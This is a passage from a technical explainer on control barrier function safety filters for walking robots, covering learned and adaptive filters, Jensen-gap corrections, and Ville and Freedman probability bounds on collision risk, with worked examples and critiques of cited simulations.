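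At runtime, the layer searches for the command closest to the desired one that keeps the critic's estimate at or above α·V under the disturbance network's attack. (The paper also allows a more general function of V in place of α·V.) The layer uses only the networks and needs no equations of motion. Oh and colleagues call the result a robust Q-CBF, after the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which scores pairs of states and actions.

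The learned safety filter was first tested on a simulated inverted pendulum, which fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees. This system is small enough to compute the true safe set on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. Both were much larger than the safe sets of two barrier functions designed by hand. All of the filters kept the pendulum safe in all 20 runs that started near the edges of their own safe sets.

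The second test used a simulation of the four-legged Go2 with 36 state variables. The adversary could push the torso anywhere and in any direction with up to 50 N, and a run failed if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 runs, the robot stayed safe in 16% with its walking controller alone and in 100% with the robust Q-CBF. Another filter left the walking controller alone until the predicted value turned negative, then switched to a fallback controller. It kept the robot safe in 38% of runs and switched so often that the robot made little progress.

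With an exact V, the switching filter should have been just as safe as the Q-CBF, so its 38% reflects the networks. Oh and colleagues attribute the failures to approximation errors, which matter more for a filter that intervenes at the last moment. The Q-CBF intervenes earlier and has more room for error, but it depends on the same kind of approximation. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the learned filter does not automatically inherit the guarantees of the exact solution, and suggest statistical calibration or checks in a fast simulator to recover some of them.

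The 100% also comes from a favourable test. The adversary in the runs was the same disturbance network that the Q-CBF used to choose its commands, so the filter always predicted the next push correctly. A differently trained adversary might find pushes that the filter doesn't predict. Even against the adversary tested, 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

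*MAGICS* (2024), which introduced the training method, provides some hardware evidence. It tested a learned filter on a real Go2 while a person tugged at the robot, which stayed up for the whole 25 seconds under forces that peaked above 120 N. The person was a strong disturbance but not an optimal adversary, and one 25-second test can't show much about the worst case.

The definition of failure matters as much as the adversary. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a Go2 quadruped jumping over a 25 cm gap, both in simulation with pushes of up to 30 N and in hardware. A baseline that only had to reach the far side without failing often fell on landing, because its objective did not cover what happened afterwards. A filter that also had to keep the robot safe after landing succeeded much more often. These experiments cover only the robot's own balance and movement. A filter that keeps a humanoid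 away from pedestrians would need a game that includes the pedestrians.

### Learning the margin, or the model

Predictive barrier functions keep the reduced-order model and tighten its barrier condition by a learned margin. Compton and colleagues define this margin as the smallest one that keeps the full robot safe in a simulation run forward from its current state. The margin depends on everything the robot is doing, so it can be small when the robot is able to react and large when it isn't. The researchers prove that the robot stays safe with the exact margin, and that such a margin exists if the robot follows commands to within a bounded error, under further assumptions about how quickly it does so.

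One method finds the margin by simulating the robot, looking for the worst violation of the barrier condition, raising the margin in proportion, and repeating. It was tested on ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that balances with three flywheels, in a space full of obstacles. The filter without a margin broke the safety constraint several times. Calculating the margin during operation kept the robot safe, but ran at only about 5 Hz. A neural network trained on simulations in advance also kept it safe and ran at 100 Hz, fast enough to follow each hop. The learned margin rose while the robot was in the air, where it can't change its velocity, and dropped when the foot touched the ground.

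ARCHER is very sensitive to the position of its centre of mass, which engineers know only roughly, so the simulations used a range of positions. The training also penalised a margin that was too small more heavily than one that was too large. This kind of penalty makes the network estimate a high quantile of the required margin rather than its maximum, so the network on the robot covers most of the simulated cases but lacks the theorem's worst-case guarantee. Covering most cases may well be enough for a hopping robot.

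Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, present a filter that reduces uncertainty while the robot is running. It relies on a backup controller, a cautious manoeuvre that engineers have already proved safe. The filter allows a command only if it predicts that the robot could still switch safely to the backup. This prediction depends on quantities such as mass and drag, which engineers know only to within a range. An estimator narrows the range as data comes in, and the filter tightens its conditions to account for the remaining error, so it is most cautious at the start and becomes less cautious as the estimates improve.

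Daş and colleagues tested their robust backup filter in simulation on a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor that was about 59% heavier than the filter's initial model assumed. An ordinary backup filter acted too late and let the quadrotor drop below its minimum height, but the robust version kept it safe. The researchers note that the robust filter's optimisation can fail to find an allowed command, especially at the start, when the uncertainty is largest. The robot then has to switch to the backup controller.

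For a humanoid, this approach seems best suited to something like an unknown payload, whose mass stays the same from one step to the next. Foot slip varies, so an estimator cannot learn it as a fixed quantity. Engineers would also need a backup controller that they can prove safe for every value in the range, and even "stop and stand" is hard to prove safe for a robot that walks with a black-box network.

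### What "guaranteed" covers

The tightened rule guarantees safety only if the real residual lies in the disturbance set. In the walking example, the 11 cm bound is for a pedestrian who stands still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 47 cm per footstep, and this motion counts as part of the residual unless the model predicts it. If it doesn't, the two could collide within a footstep or two even though the proof is correct.

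Small excesses do less damage, at least when α is low. If h can fall short by 0.6 at every step instead of the assumed 0.5, the input-to-state safety argument applies only to the excess of 0.1. With α = 0.5, h stays above −0.2, which is an overlap of 4 cm. With α = 0.99, the bound is −10 and again rules out nothing. A single oversized residual is less of a problem, because at h = 1 and α = 0.5 the shortfall would have to exceed 1, twice the assumed bound, before the robot could leave the safe set.

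Enlarging the disturbance set quickly reduces the space in which the robot can move. With α = 0.5, doubling δ from 0.5 to 1 raises the minimum clearance at which the robot may stand still from 21 cm to 45 cm. At δ = 2.5 the minimum is 1.4 m, and at δ = 5 no clearance is enough. In a corridor 1.2 m wide, a robot with a radius of 38 cm has at most 22 cm of clearance on each side. With δ = 0.5 it can just about walk down the middle. With δ = 1, the layer has no command it may send, because every command that moves the robot away from one wall moves it towards the other.

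## The expected barrier value and the barrier value at the expected state

In the corridor example, the robot has 22 cm of clearance on each side. Let y be its distance from the middle in metres and let h = 0.22² − y², which is 0.048 in the middle and zero when the robot touches a wall. Suppose the robot is in the middle and its next step will move it 25 cm to the left or right with equal probability, which is more than any usable walking controller sways. It hits a wall either way, so h is −0.014 in both cases and on average. But the robot's average position is still the middle of the corridor, where h is highest.

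The expected condition uses the average of h, E[h(xₖ₊₁)]. Many safety layers instead calculate h at the average next state, h(E[xₖ₊₁]). Control engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the layer treats the average outcome as certain. In the corridor with α = 0.9, a certainty-equivalent layer sends the command because it calculates a value of 0.048, above the required minimum of 0.044.

Certainty equivalence is popular because it needs only the average residual, not its full distribution. If that average is zero, a filter that ignores the residual is certainty-equivalent. Cosner and colleagues (2023) make this point about the filter that Agrawal and Sreenath used for their two-legged robot.

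### Jensen's inequality

Whether certainty equivalence is too optimistic depends on the shape of h. A function is concave if its graph bends downwards like a dome, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never rises above it. A convex function bends upwards like a bowl. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proposed in 1906, gives

E[h(x)] ≤ h(E[x]) if h is concave, and E[h(x)] ≥ h(E[x]) if h is convex.

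With two equally likely outcomes, the expected value of h is the height of the midpoint of the straight line between the two outcomes on the graph of h. If the graph is dome-shaped, it passes above that midpoint, so h at the expected state is greater than the expected value of h. If the graph is a straight line, the two are equal.

For a concave h, the Jensen gap is the amount by which h at the average next state exceeds the average of h. The certainty-equivalent check is easier to pass than the expected condition by exactly this amount. The earlier gamble, with h = 1 − exp(−5 × clearance), fails the expected condition because the average of h is 0.060, below the required 0.569. But h at the average clearance of 0.23 m is 0.683, which passes the certainty-equivalent check, so a layer using that check would send a command that ends in a collision one time in ten.

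Plain clearance to a pedestrian, by contrast, is a convex function of position, because distance from a point is convex. If the robot's centre is 1.18 m from the pedestrian's and the residual moves it 10 cm sideways in either direction, it ends up 4 mm further away. The average clearance is therefore 4 mm more than the clearance at the average position, so certainty equivalence is conservative. The exponential version curves downwards along the line towards the pedestrian and upwards across it, so it is neither concave nor convex over the whole floor.

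### The covariance correction

A second-order Taylor expansion limits how large the Jensen gap can be. Take a state with a single coordinate, let μ be its average at the next step and let e be the deviation from that average. Taylor's theorem gives

h(μ + e) = h(μ) + h′(μ)·e + ½·h″(c)·e²

for some point c between μ and μ + e. Now average both sides. The first term is a constant. The second term vanishes because the average deviation is zero, which leaves only the curvature term. If the curvature h″ is never larger than λ in size, that term is at least −½·λ·e², and the average of e² is the variance.

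The argument is the same for a state with several coordinates. The curvature bound λ then limits how sharply h bends in any direction, and the average squared deviation is the sum of the variances of the coordinates, which is the trace of the covariance matrix:

E[h(x)] ≥ h(E[x]) − (λ/2) × trace of the covariance.

The function h = 1 − x² is a good check. Its second derivative is −2 everywhere, so λ = 2 and the correction equals the variance σ². Calculating the average directly gives

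E[1 − x²] = 1 − μ² − σ² = h(μ) − σ²,

so the correction is exact. In the earlier example with standard normal noise, the variance is 1, which is why the average of h was zero although the command centred the state where h is 1.

The correction is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. Mishra (2026) proves in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* that if the curvature of a convex function lies between m and M, the gap lies between mσ²/2 and Mσ²/2. The same result holds for a concave h with the sign flipped. Mishra warns that a single curvature bound can be useless for functions such as exponentials, whose curvature changes by orders of magnitude.

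The theorem's bounds on the gap can be very loose, as they are for the gamble. As clearance rises from −0.4 m to 0.3 m, the magnitude of the curvature of 1 − exp(−5 × clearance) falls from about 185 to 5.6. The variance is 0.044, so the theorem puts the gap between 0.12 and 4.1, and the true gap is 0.62. A layer that subtracted 4.1 would reject every command whenever the robot was in the safe set, because h cannot exceed 1.

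Using the curvature at the average state gives a correction of only 0.17, because the rare collision lies far out on one side, where h falls much more steeply. Mishra's expansion has a further term for this lopsidedness, or skewness, but adding it raises the correction only to 0.34, about half the true gap. Underestimating the gap makes the robot look safer than it is.

Another way to limit the gap is to divide the range of x into pieces and bound the curvature separately on each, as Mishra does. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (2017) derives a sharper bound that requires only that the second derivative exists. Cosner and colleagues also suggest estimating the gap from samples, which gives up certainty but needs no curvature bound.

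Cosner and colleagues prove the covariance correction for concave h. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* drops that assumption, so the bound also covers non-concave functions with bounded curvature. The paper also adapts the correction to systems whose state is known only through noisy measurements. A Kalman filter estimates the state by combining the model's predictions with the measurements, and the safety layer applies the barrier condition to this estimate. The correction then grows with the measurement noise and the uncertainty of the estimate. The estimate must also stay some distance inside the safe set, so that the true state is still safe when the estimate is slightly wrong. The derivation assumes a linear model and normally distributed noise, assumptions that a humanoid satisfies only roughly.

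### Three controllers

Cosner and colleagues compare three controllers, which differ only in the condition that a command has to satisfy:

- Expectation-based: E[h(F(x, u) + d)] ≥ α·h(x)
- Certainty-equivalent: h(F(x, u) + E[d]) ≥ α·h(x)
- Jensen-corrected: h(F(x, u) + E[d]) − c ≥ α·h(x)

Here F(x, u) is the model's prediction and c is a number that engineers choose in advance. If c is at least (λ/2) times the trace of the residual's covariance, the Jensen-corrected controller also satisfies the expected condition:

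E[h(F(x, u) + d)] ≥ h(F(x, u) + E[d]) − c ≥ α·h(x).

If engineers choose a smaller c, the average of h can miss its target by at most the difference. Choosing c = 0 gives certainty equivalence.

Which of these a robot can run depends on whether the optimisation is convex. In a convex problem, the allowed commands form a region without dents or holes, so a command better than all its neighbours is the best overall, and standard solvers find it quickly. Continuous-time barrier conditions are usually linear in the command, which makes the problem convex. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, says such filters run hundreds to thousands of times per second.

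Discrete-time conditions are convex only under further assumptions. If h is concave and the predicted state depends linearly on the command, the certainty-equivalent, Jensen-corrected and expectation-based problems are all convex, because subtracting a constant from a concave function or averaging concave functions gives another concave function. But the expectation-based solver has to average h over all residuals for every command it considers, and there is usually no formula for that average. There is one for h = 1 − x², and with c = σ² the expectation-based and Jensen-corrected controllers are then identical.

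If h is convex, as with plain distance to a pedestrian, Jensen's inequality makes the expected barrier value at least as large as the barrier value at the expected state, so the certainty-equivalent controller satisfies the expected condition without correction. But the robot must then stay outside a disc. A robot heading straight for the middle of the disc could pass on the left or the right, and a solver that improves its guess in small steps may settle on the worse side. Cosner and colleagues consider such problems potentially impractical to solve.

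Certainty equivalence is too optimistic in exactly the cases where the optimisation is easy, such as a corridor or a narrow path. The Jensen-corrected controller is designed for these cases and adds almost no computation. For the G1, Yang and colleagues use a correction derived for a single obstacle.

### What the simulations compared

The simplest simulation has one coordinate, which must stay between −1 and 1:

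xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 2 + uₖ + σ·dₖ, with dₖ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The desired command is zero, so without a safety layer the state would move by 2 at every step and leave the safe set almost immediately. Cosner and colleagues ran the Jensen-corrected controller in 500 one-second trials, with σ between 0 and 0.2. They used h = 1 − x², c = σ² and α = 1 − σ². A larger α would leave no allowed command at x = 0, because even a perfectly centred prediction gives only 1 − σ² after the correction. The simulation did not include a certainty-equivalent controller, so it tests the theory's probability bound but not the benefit of the correction.

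The second simulation does compare controllers. A 1 kg point mass moves on a plane and has to stay inside a square with 1 m sides. The desired command pushes it hard towards the right-hand wall, and a random force disturbs it every 0.05 s. In 500 trials starting from the centre, the expectation-based controller left the square less often than the certainty-equivalent one, and by smaller distances.

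The barrier function in this test is the distance to the nearest wall, which is not differentiable where two walls are equally near. The covariance correction requires a second derivative, so it doesn't apply, and the exact expected value has no closed form. Cosner and colleagues replaced the expected value with a smooth, conservative approximation that keeps the optimization problem convex.

This approximation probably explains much of the improvement. Near the middle of a wall, the distance to the wall is linear in position, so the Jensen gap is nearly zero and the exact expected condition would allow almost the same commands as certainty equivalence. The test therefore supports the cautious approximation more than averaging the barrier value.

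The third simulation is the closest to humanoid walking. A simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, had to walk along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide. Random disturbances to its position and velocity simulated uneven ground. The simulation covered the whole body, but the safety layer used only position and heading, with h = 0.5² − y². The desired command was to walk forward at 0.2 m/s and turn back towards the path's direction.

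Cosner and colleagues first recorded 15 minutes of walking under this command to estimate the residual. On average, the robot ended each model step 1.3 cm behind the predicted position and 3.4 mm to one side of it. The trace of the covariance was 0.000548, and since λ = 2 for this h, they set c to the same value. They then ran 50 trials each with the desired command alone, with an ordinary filter that assumes a zero residual, and with the Jensen-corrected controller, using α = 0.99 for both filters. The desired command alone produced the largest violations, and the Jensen-corrected controller produced the fewest and the smallest, though they did not publish counts.

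The Jensen-corrected controller differs from the ordinary filter in using both the average residual and the covariance correction. The effects of the two can be roughly separated using the published numbers. Suppose the robot faces straight along the path and has no sideways command, so that only the average residual carries it towards one edge. The table shows how far from the middle of the path the robot would get before each version of the filter intervened.

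| What the filter includes | Distance from the middle when it steps in |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 cm (the edge) |
| Covariance correction only | 44 cm |
| Average residual only | 26 cm |
| Both | 22 cm |

When the ordinary filter predicts that the robot will stay at the same y, it doesn't intervene until the robot reaches the edge, because h ≥ 0.99·h always holds inside the path. Adding the average residual moves the intervention 24 cm inwards, and the covariance correction moves it only another 4 or 5 cm. That correction is still larger than the Jensen gap, which here is the variance of y alone, because the trace also includes the variances of forward position and heading, which don't affect h.

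The natural comparison would have been a certainty-equivalent controller that used the measured average residual, and it might have done nearly as well on this path. The correction matters more when the residual varies a lot around a small average, as in the corridor example. For a G1 that sways from side to side as it walks, the gap depends on how much of the sway the model already predicts.

Cosner and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. In the square, this bound was far above the share of runs that left the set, and they describe it as often quite conservative. In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, they replaced the inequality behind the bound with Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for how much h can vary in a single step.

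## From an expected condition to a probability over many steps

The expected condition covers only the next step, and it can hold even when that step has a one in ten chance of ending in a collision. Pedestrian safety is better measured by the probability that the robot hits someone at any point in the next few seconds.

The K-step exit probability is the probability that the robot leaves the safe set at least once in the next K steps, which happens if h is negative at any of those steps. A robot that bumps into someone at step 3 and backs away at step 4 has still exited.

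If the layer meets the expected condition at every step, the geometric argument for an exact model applies to the average of h, which after K steps is at least αᴷ·h(x₀). In the walking example, with h = 1 now (a clearance of 21 cm) and α = 0.99, the average after ten footsteps is at least 0.904. But this average is taken over many possible runs, and most of them could have hit the pedestrian as long as the few others ended up far enough away to pull the average up. Ruling that out requires a result about the whole path.

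### Supermartingales

A supermartingale is a random process that does not rise on average, whatever has happened so far:

E[Wₖ₊₁] ≤ Wₖ, given everything known at step k.

A gambler's money at a roulette table is a simple example. On a wheel with a single zero, a £1 bet on red wins with probability 18/37, so the gambler loses an average of 2.7p per spin. The money can go up for a while, but no run of past results makes the next spin favourable.

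Suppose the gambler arrives with £10, cannot borrow, and will leave on reaching £40. On leaving, the gambler has at most £10 on average. If the probability of reaching £40 is q, that average is at least 40q, because the other outcomes are worth zero or more. So q is at most 25%. (With £1 bets the true figure is about 9%.) The general version is Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If W is a supermartingale that never goes below zero, then

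P[W ever exceeds λ] ≤ W₀/λ.

Cosner and colleagues compare Ville's inequality, which covers every step at once, to Markov's inequality, which gives the same kind of bound for a single random variable.

Ville's inequality would be false if the gambler could borrow without limit. A gambler who doubled a £1 stake after each loss would then be certain to finish £1 ahead eventually, even though every spin is unfavourable.

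### The bound from Ville's inequality

To apply this to the robot, we need a process that rises when the robot gets closer to danger and doesn't rise on average. Suppose h never exceeds an upper bound B, and let

Wₖ = B/αᴷ − h(xₖ)/αᵏ.

This is never negative for k up to K, because h is at most B and 1/αᵏ is at most 1/αᴷ. It is also a supermartingale. The expected condition says that the average of h(xₖ₊₁) is at least α·h(xₖ), and dividing by αᵏ⁺¹ gives

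E[h(xₖ₊₁)]/αᵏ⁺¹ ≥ h(xₖ)/αᵏ,

so the term that W subtracts does not shrink on average.

If the robot leaves the safe set at some step, h is negative there and W is greater than B/αᴷ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of that is at most W₀ divided by B/αᴷ, which works out to

exit probability ≤ 1 − αᴷ·h(x₀)/B.

In the walking example, B = 10 and K = 10, so W starts at 10.06 and an exit takes it past 11.06. The bound on the probability of an exit is 10.06/11.06, or about 91%.

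The layer has to meet the expected condition at every step until the robot exits. Fushimi and colleagues prove a version in which the process stops at the first exit, so the layer doesn't need to be able to find a command after that.

The idea is much older than robot safety filters. Cosner and colleagues describe their 2023 theorem as a reframing of a result in Harold Kushner's 1967 work on stochastic stability. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) also derives its bounds directly from Kushner's theorems. According to *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025), related methods are widely used and typically rely on Ville's inequality.

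Those related methods use a c-martingale, a process whose average may rise by up to a constant c at each step. For a barrier function, the average of h may fall by up to c, and the bound becomes 1 − (h(x₀) − c·K)/B. This suits a robot that drifts at a steady rate but fits a decay factor poorly. With α = 0.99 and h up to 10, the average can fall by as much as 0.1 in one step, so c must be 0.1, and the bound reaches 100% by the tenth footstep. Santoyo and colleagues use a condition that accounts for proportional decay, and their bounds are never worse than the c-martingale ones.

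A 91% bound on the probability of a collision is still useless, because it uses only h(x₀)/B and doesn't account for how noisy the robot is. Even for a robot with no disturbance, the bound starting from h = 1 would be at least 90%.

The bound cannot be much lower without more information. For example, a robot at h = 1 could jump to just under h = 10 with probability a little over 0.099 and otherwise end up just touching the pedestrian. Its average h after the jump is 0.99, so it satisfies the expected condition, yet it collides about 90% of the time. No humanoid can jump that far backwards in one footstep, but the theorem's assumptions don't rule it out.

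The bound also depends on the choice of h. Raising g from 0.5 to 5 in the exponential barrier function puts h at 65% of its maximum for a clearance of 21 cm, instead of 10%, and lowers the bound for ten footsteps to 41%. But the larger g also makes the expected condition harder to satisfy, as the gamble showed.

Fushimi and colleagues extend this in a simulation of an inverted pendulum that must stay near upright for 100 steps. The linear form above bounds the exit probability at 21.1%, a squared function of h at 0.16%, and an exponential one at 0.10%. Each bound needs a filter that enforces its matching condition, so the three figures come from different filters, and part of the improvement comes from stricter control.

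The upper bound B is also a restriction. Plain clearance to a pedestrian has no maximum, so the theorem does not apply to it. Without B, W could fall arbitrarily far below zero.

### Freedman's inequality

In *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, Cosner and colleagues drop the upper bound. Instead, they assume the shortfall bound δ from worst-case certification and a bound σ² on the variance of h at the next step, given everything known so far.

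The proof starts like the one for input-to-state safety, but it keeps the actual shortfall sᵢ at each step, the amount by which h falls below its predicted average, instead of replacing it with δ:

h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏ·h(x₀) − (αᵏ⁻¹·s₁ + αᵏ⁻²·s₂ + … + sₖ).

If h(xₖ) is negative, the sum in brackets must be greater than αᵏ·h(x₀). Multiplying both sides by αᴷ⁻ᵏ puts every step on the same scale: the robot can leave the safe set only if the weighted shortfalls add up to more than

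L = αᴷ·h(x₀).

L is the total shortfall that h can have before it may become negative. In the walking example, L is 0.904 and each footstep can add up to 0.5 to the total. The worst-case argument assumes that every footstep adds 0.5, so it no longer guarantees h ≥ 0 after the second footstep. But the shortfall averages zero, and a footstep on which h is higher than predicted reduces the total. The question is how likely the total is to exceed 0.904 at any time.

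The statistician David Freedman answered this in 1975. Dividing the shortfalls by δ makes the largest possible one equal to 1. Let M be the weighted running total of the scaled shortfalls, and let V be the sum of their variances so far. Then, for any positive number γ,

exp(γ·M − (e^γ − 1 − γ)·V)

is a supermartingale that starts at 1. It can never be negative, because an exponential is always positive, so the stopping argument behind Ville's inequality applies to it. This is how the method avoids the upper bound on h.

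The final step is to choose the γ that gives the lowest probability. The result is

exit probability ≤ (v/(b + v))^(b + v) · e^b,

with b = L/δ and v = σ²·K/δ².

Here b is the budget divided by the worst-case shortfall, and v is the total variance divided by the square of that shortfall. In the walking example, b = 0.904/0.5 = 1.81 and v = 0.01 × 10/0.25 = 0.4. This gives (0.4/2.21)^2.21 × e^1.81 = 0.023 × 6.10, or about 14%.

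So for the same robot and the same ten footsteps, the bound falls from 91% to 14%, while the worst-case argument cannot certify h ≥ 0 at all. The bound should tighten further, because Cosner and colleagues round up the variance. Since α is less than 1, early shortfalls count for less by the end, and the sum of their squared weights is about 9.2 instead of 10. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses the exact sum, which lowers the bound to 12.7%.

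Even that is probably far from the true risk. Suppose h is 0.02 above its average on 25 footsteps in 26 and 0.5 below it on the other. This gives exactly δ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. If the average of h falls by 1% per footstep, the robot leaves the safe set within ten footsteps only about 0.8% of the time.

Lowering α has the opposite effect here to its effect in worst-case certification. With α = 0.9, the budget after ten footsteps is 0.35 instead of 0.904, and the bound rises from 14% to 66%. A lower α lets the average of h fall closer to zero, where an ordinary shortfall is enough to cause an exit. On the G1, Yang and colleagues solve the formula for the α that meets a target risk.

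Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight as Ville's if

L·δ ≥ σ²·K and L ≤ B − 2.6·δ,

where 2.6 is a rounded value of 1/(2·ln 2 − 1). Freedman's bound rises with the variance, so it is enough to check the largest variance that the first condition allows. The formula then simplifies to e^(−0.386·L/δ). Ville's bound, 1 − L/B, is a straight line in L. Both equal 1 when L = 0, but the exponential drops faster and stays below the line until L is close to B.

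In the walking example, L·δ is 0.45 and σ²·K is 0.1, so the first condition holds comfortably, but it stops holding after 35 footsteps, or about 12 seconds of walking. The second condition requires L to be at most 8.7. Cosner and colleagues describe the range as conservative, and in this example Freedman's bound remains lower for some time after the 35th footstep.

### Why the bound still needs δ

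The expected condition still relies on a worst-case number, δ, which bounds any single shortfall. The proof needs this bound because it takes the average of an exponential. Without the bound, a very large shortfall could make that average very large even when the variance is small, and the process would no longer be a supermartingale.

The variance bound σ² is also a kind of worst case, because it must hold at every step and in every state the robot might reach, including during a stumble. When engineers know only that the disturbance never exceeds some d_max, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* shows how to derive δ and σ from it. If h changes by at most ℓ per metre, then δ = 2·ℓ·d_max and σ = ℓ·d_max are valid choices.

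An overly cautious δ is less of a problem for Freedman's bound than for the tightened worst-case rule, under which raising δ quickly left the robot with nowhere to stand. In the walking example, the bound rises from 14% at δ = 0.5 to 24% at δ = 1 and 38% at δ = 2, and the robot may still stand where it is.

It is possible to do without δ entirely. Doob's inequality, a standard result about martingales, yields a version of Cantelli's inequality for a whole path:

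exit probability ≤ σ²·K/(σ²·K + L²).

In the walking example, the variance-only bound is 11%, slightly better than Freedman's 14%, but it falls slowly as the robot's starting clearance grows. If the robot starts at h = 3, a clearance of 71 cm, the variance-only bound is 1.3% and Freedman's is about 0.004%. Engineers who need risks well below 1% have a good reason to find a δ.

Sometimes a single shortfall has no hard limit δ, as with normally distributed noise. Kaypak and colleagues instead allow a shortfall to exceed δ with probability ζ at each step. Their bound adds K·ζ to Freedman's formula to cover the chance that at least one of the K steps exceeds δ. Engineers can then choose any δ. A smaller δ lowers the Freedman term but raises ζ.

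For normal noise, ζ is at most exp(−δ²/(2σ²)), where σ depends on the steepness of h and the spread of the noise. In the walking example, with σ = 0.1 and K = 10, the best choice is δ ≈ 0.4, which gives a total of about 10.6%. With δ = 0.3, the extra term alone would be 11%. The method requires knowing the shape of the distribution's tail, where recordings of ordinary walking provide the least data.

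Kaypak and colleagues apply the theory to a barrier function that a neural network learns along with the dynamics. The network's last layer keeps h between −1 and 1, so δ = 2 is always valid and needs no estimation. But h(x₀) is at most 1, so a worst-case shortfall of 2 in a single step is at least twice the starting value. They propose the tail version because a limit based only on the range of h can be this loose.

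Engineers can also divide the disturbance into a random part and a worst-case part. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) proves bounds for systems whose next state depends partly on chance and partly on an adversary's choices. One example is a water tank with random rainfall and worst-case demand within a given range. For a humanoid, it might make sense to treat gait sway as random and the pedestrian's movement as adversarial, since nobody has a reliable probability distribution for pedestrian movement.

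### The 2024 simulations

Cosner and colleagues first tested the Freedman bound on a system with a single number as its state:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.99·xₖ + dₖ, with h(x) = x.

The system has no controller, and the expected condition holds automatically with α = 0.99 because the noise averages zero. The experiment used three kinds of noise, all between −1 and 1. One was uniform, one was a normal distribution cut off at both ends, and one took the value −1 with probability 1/6 and the value 0.2 otherwise. For each, the probability that h falls below −ε within 1, 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps was estimated from 1,000 samples, for a range of ε.

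The Freedman bound was compared with input-to-state safety. With δ = 1, the input-to-state safety lower bound after 400 steps is about 98 below the decayed starting value. Typical variation is much smaller, with a standard deviation after 400 steps of only about 4 even for the uniform noise, which has the largest variance of the three distributions. The Freedman bound gave useful probabilities for sets far smaller than the worst-case set. It stayed above the sampled frequencies for all three distributions, but was clearly conservative.

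Their version for this test combines the two approaches by setting the probability to zero wherever the worst-case argument rules out an exit. In the walking example, the formula gives 0.26% for one footstep, but h cannot go below 0.49 in that time, so the true probability is zero.

The same method bounds the probability of a deep violation. An overlap of 10 cm corresponds to h ≈ −0.51, and the probability of exceeding that overlap within ten footsteps is at most about 2%. If the robot's assumed radius includes a 10 cm margin, this may be the more relevant bound.

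The second simulation is a simplified biped that has to walk past a round obstacle. The Hybrid Linear Inverted Pendulum model treats the robot as a mass at constant height above the standing foot. The state is the mass's horizontal position, its position relative to the foot, and its velocity. Three times a second, the controller chooses where to put the next foot. At each footstep, a random disturbance of size at most d_max shifts the position and velocity.

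The barrier function is the distance to the obstacle's edge, so Ville's bound doesn't apply. Because the region outside a disc isn't convex, the filter replaces the disc at each footstep with a straight wall that touches it on the side facing the robot. There is no Jensen gap with a straight wall, and a robot that satisfies the condition for the wall also satisfies it for the disc.

Cosner and colleagues ran 5,000 trials and compared the results with the theoretical bound for several values of α and d_max. They calculated δ = (5/3)·d_max and σ² = d_max²/2 for this model. With d_max = 3 cm, α = 0.99 and a starting distance of 50 cm, Freedman's bound on the probability of a collision within 30 footsteps is 2.6%. The worst-case argument rules out a collision only for the first nine footsteps.

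The guarantee weakens gradually as d_max increases, which is what engineers want. However, the simulated disturbances came from the same distribution used to calculate δ and σ. The test therefore shows how the theorem behaves when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence about whether a real biped's shortfalls would satisfy them.

### Longer runs and repeated windows

Both bounds get worse as K increases. The table shows them for the walking example, at three footsteps a second.

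| Footsteps | Time | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 s | 90% | 2% |
| 10 | 3.3 s | 91% | 14% |
| 30 | 10 s | 93% | 51% |
| 60 | 20 s | 95% | 80% |
| 180 | 1 min | 98% | 99% |

The bounds weaken as the number of steps grows, for two reasons. The budget αᴷ·h(x₀) shrinks because the expected condition lets the average of h fall by 1% at each step, leaving only 16% of the original value after a minute. The variance σ²·K in Freedman's bound also grows, because shortfalls can accumulate over more steps. After a minute, Ville's bound is slightly lower than Freedman's, but neither is informative.

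If α were 1, Ville's bound would be 1 − h(x₀)/B for any number of steps K. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan prove a bound of this type over an infinite horizon for barrier functions that are supermartingales, where their convention is that a high value means danger. The condition with α = 1 is hard to meet for a robot in a corridor. In the middle, h is already at its maximum, so any disturbance lowers it and no command can keep its average from falling.

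A robot works for hours, so engineers have to extend the guarantee beyond one window of K steps. They usually do this with the union bound (Boole's inequality), which caps the probability that at least one of several events happens at the sum of their probabilities. It doesn't require the events to be independent, so it holds even if a bad window makes the next one more dangerous.

In one simulation by Fushimi and colleagues, a point has to get past four discs in 300 steps. They calculate an exit bound for each disc and add the four together. With their settings, each disc contributes 300 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.3%, so the total should be 1.2%, although they report 0.30%. For a robot in a crowd, the sum would have one term for each pedestrian.

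The sum grows quickly over time. At 14% per ten-footstep window, it passes 100% in the eighth window, after less than half a minute. Even at 0.1% per window, an hour of walking has 1,080 windows and the sum is 108%. If each window's bound holds regardless of what happened before, multiplying the probabilities of getting through each window gives a slightly tighter bound on the probability of failure, 66% for the hour.

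To keep the total below 1% an hour, the bound for each window must be about nine in a million. With the numbers from the walking example, the robot would have to start every window at h = 3.3 or more, a clearance of about 80 cm instead of 21 cm.

The expected condition lets the average of h fall from 3.3 to about 3.0 over ten footsteps, so the next window may start closer to the pedestrian and have a higher bound. Engineers would need another rule that brings the robot back to 80 cm from the pedestrian before each window begins. If that rule sometimes fails, its probability of failure must be added to the sum of the windows' bounds.

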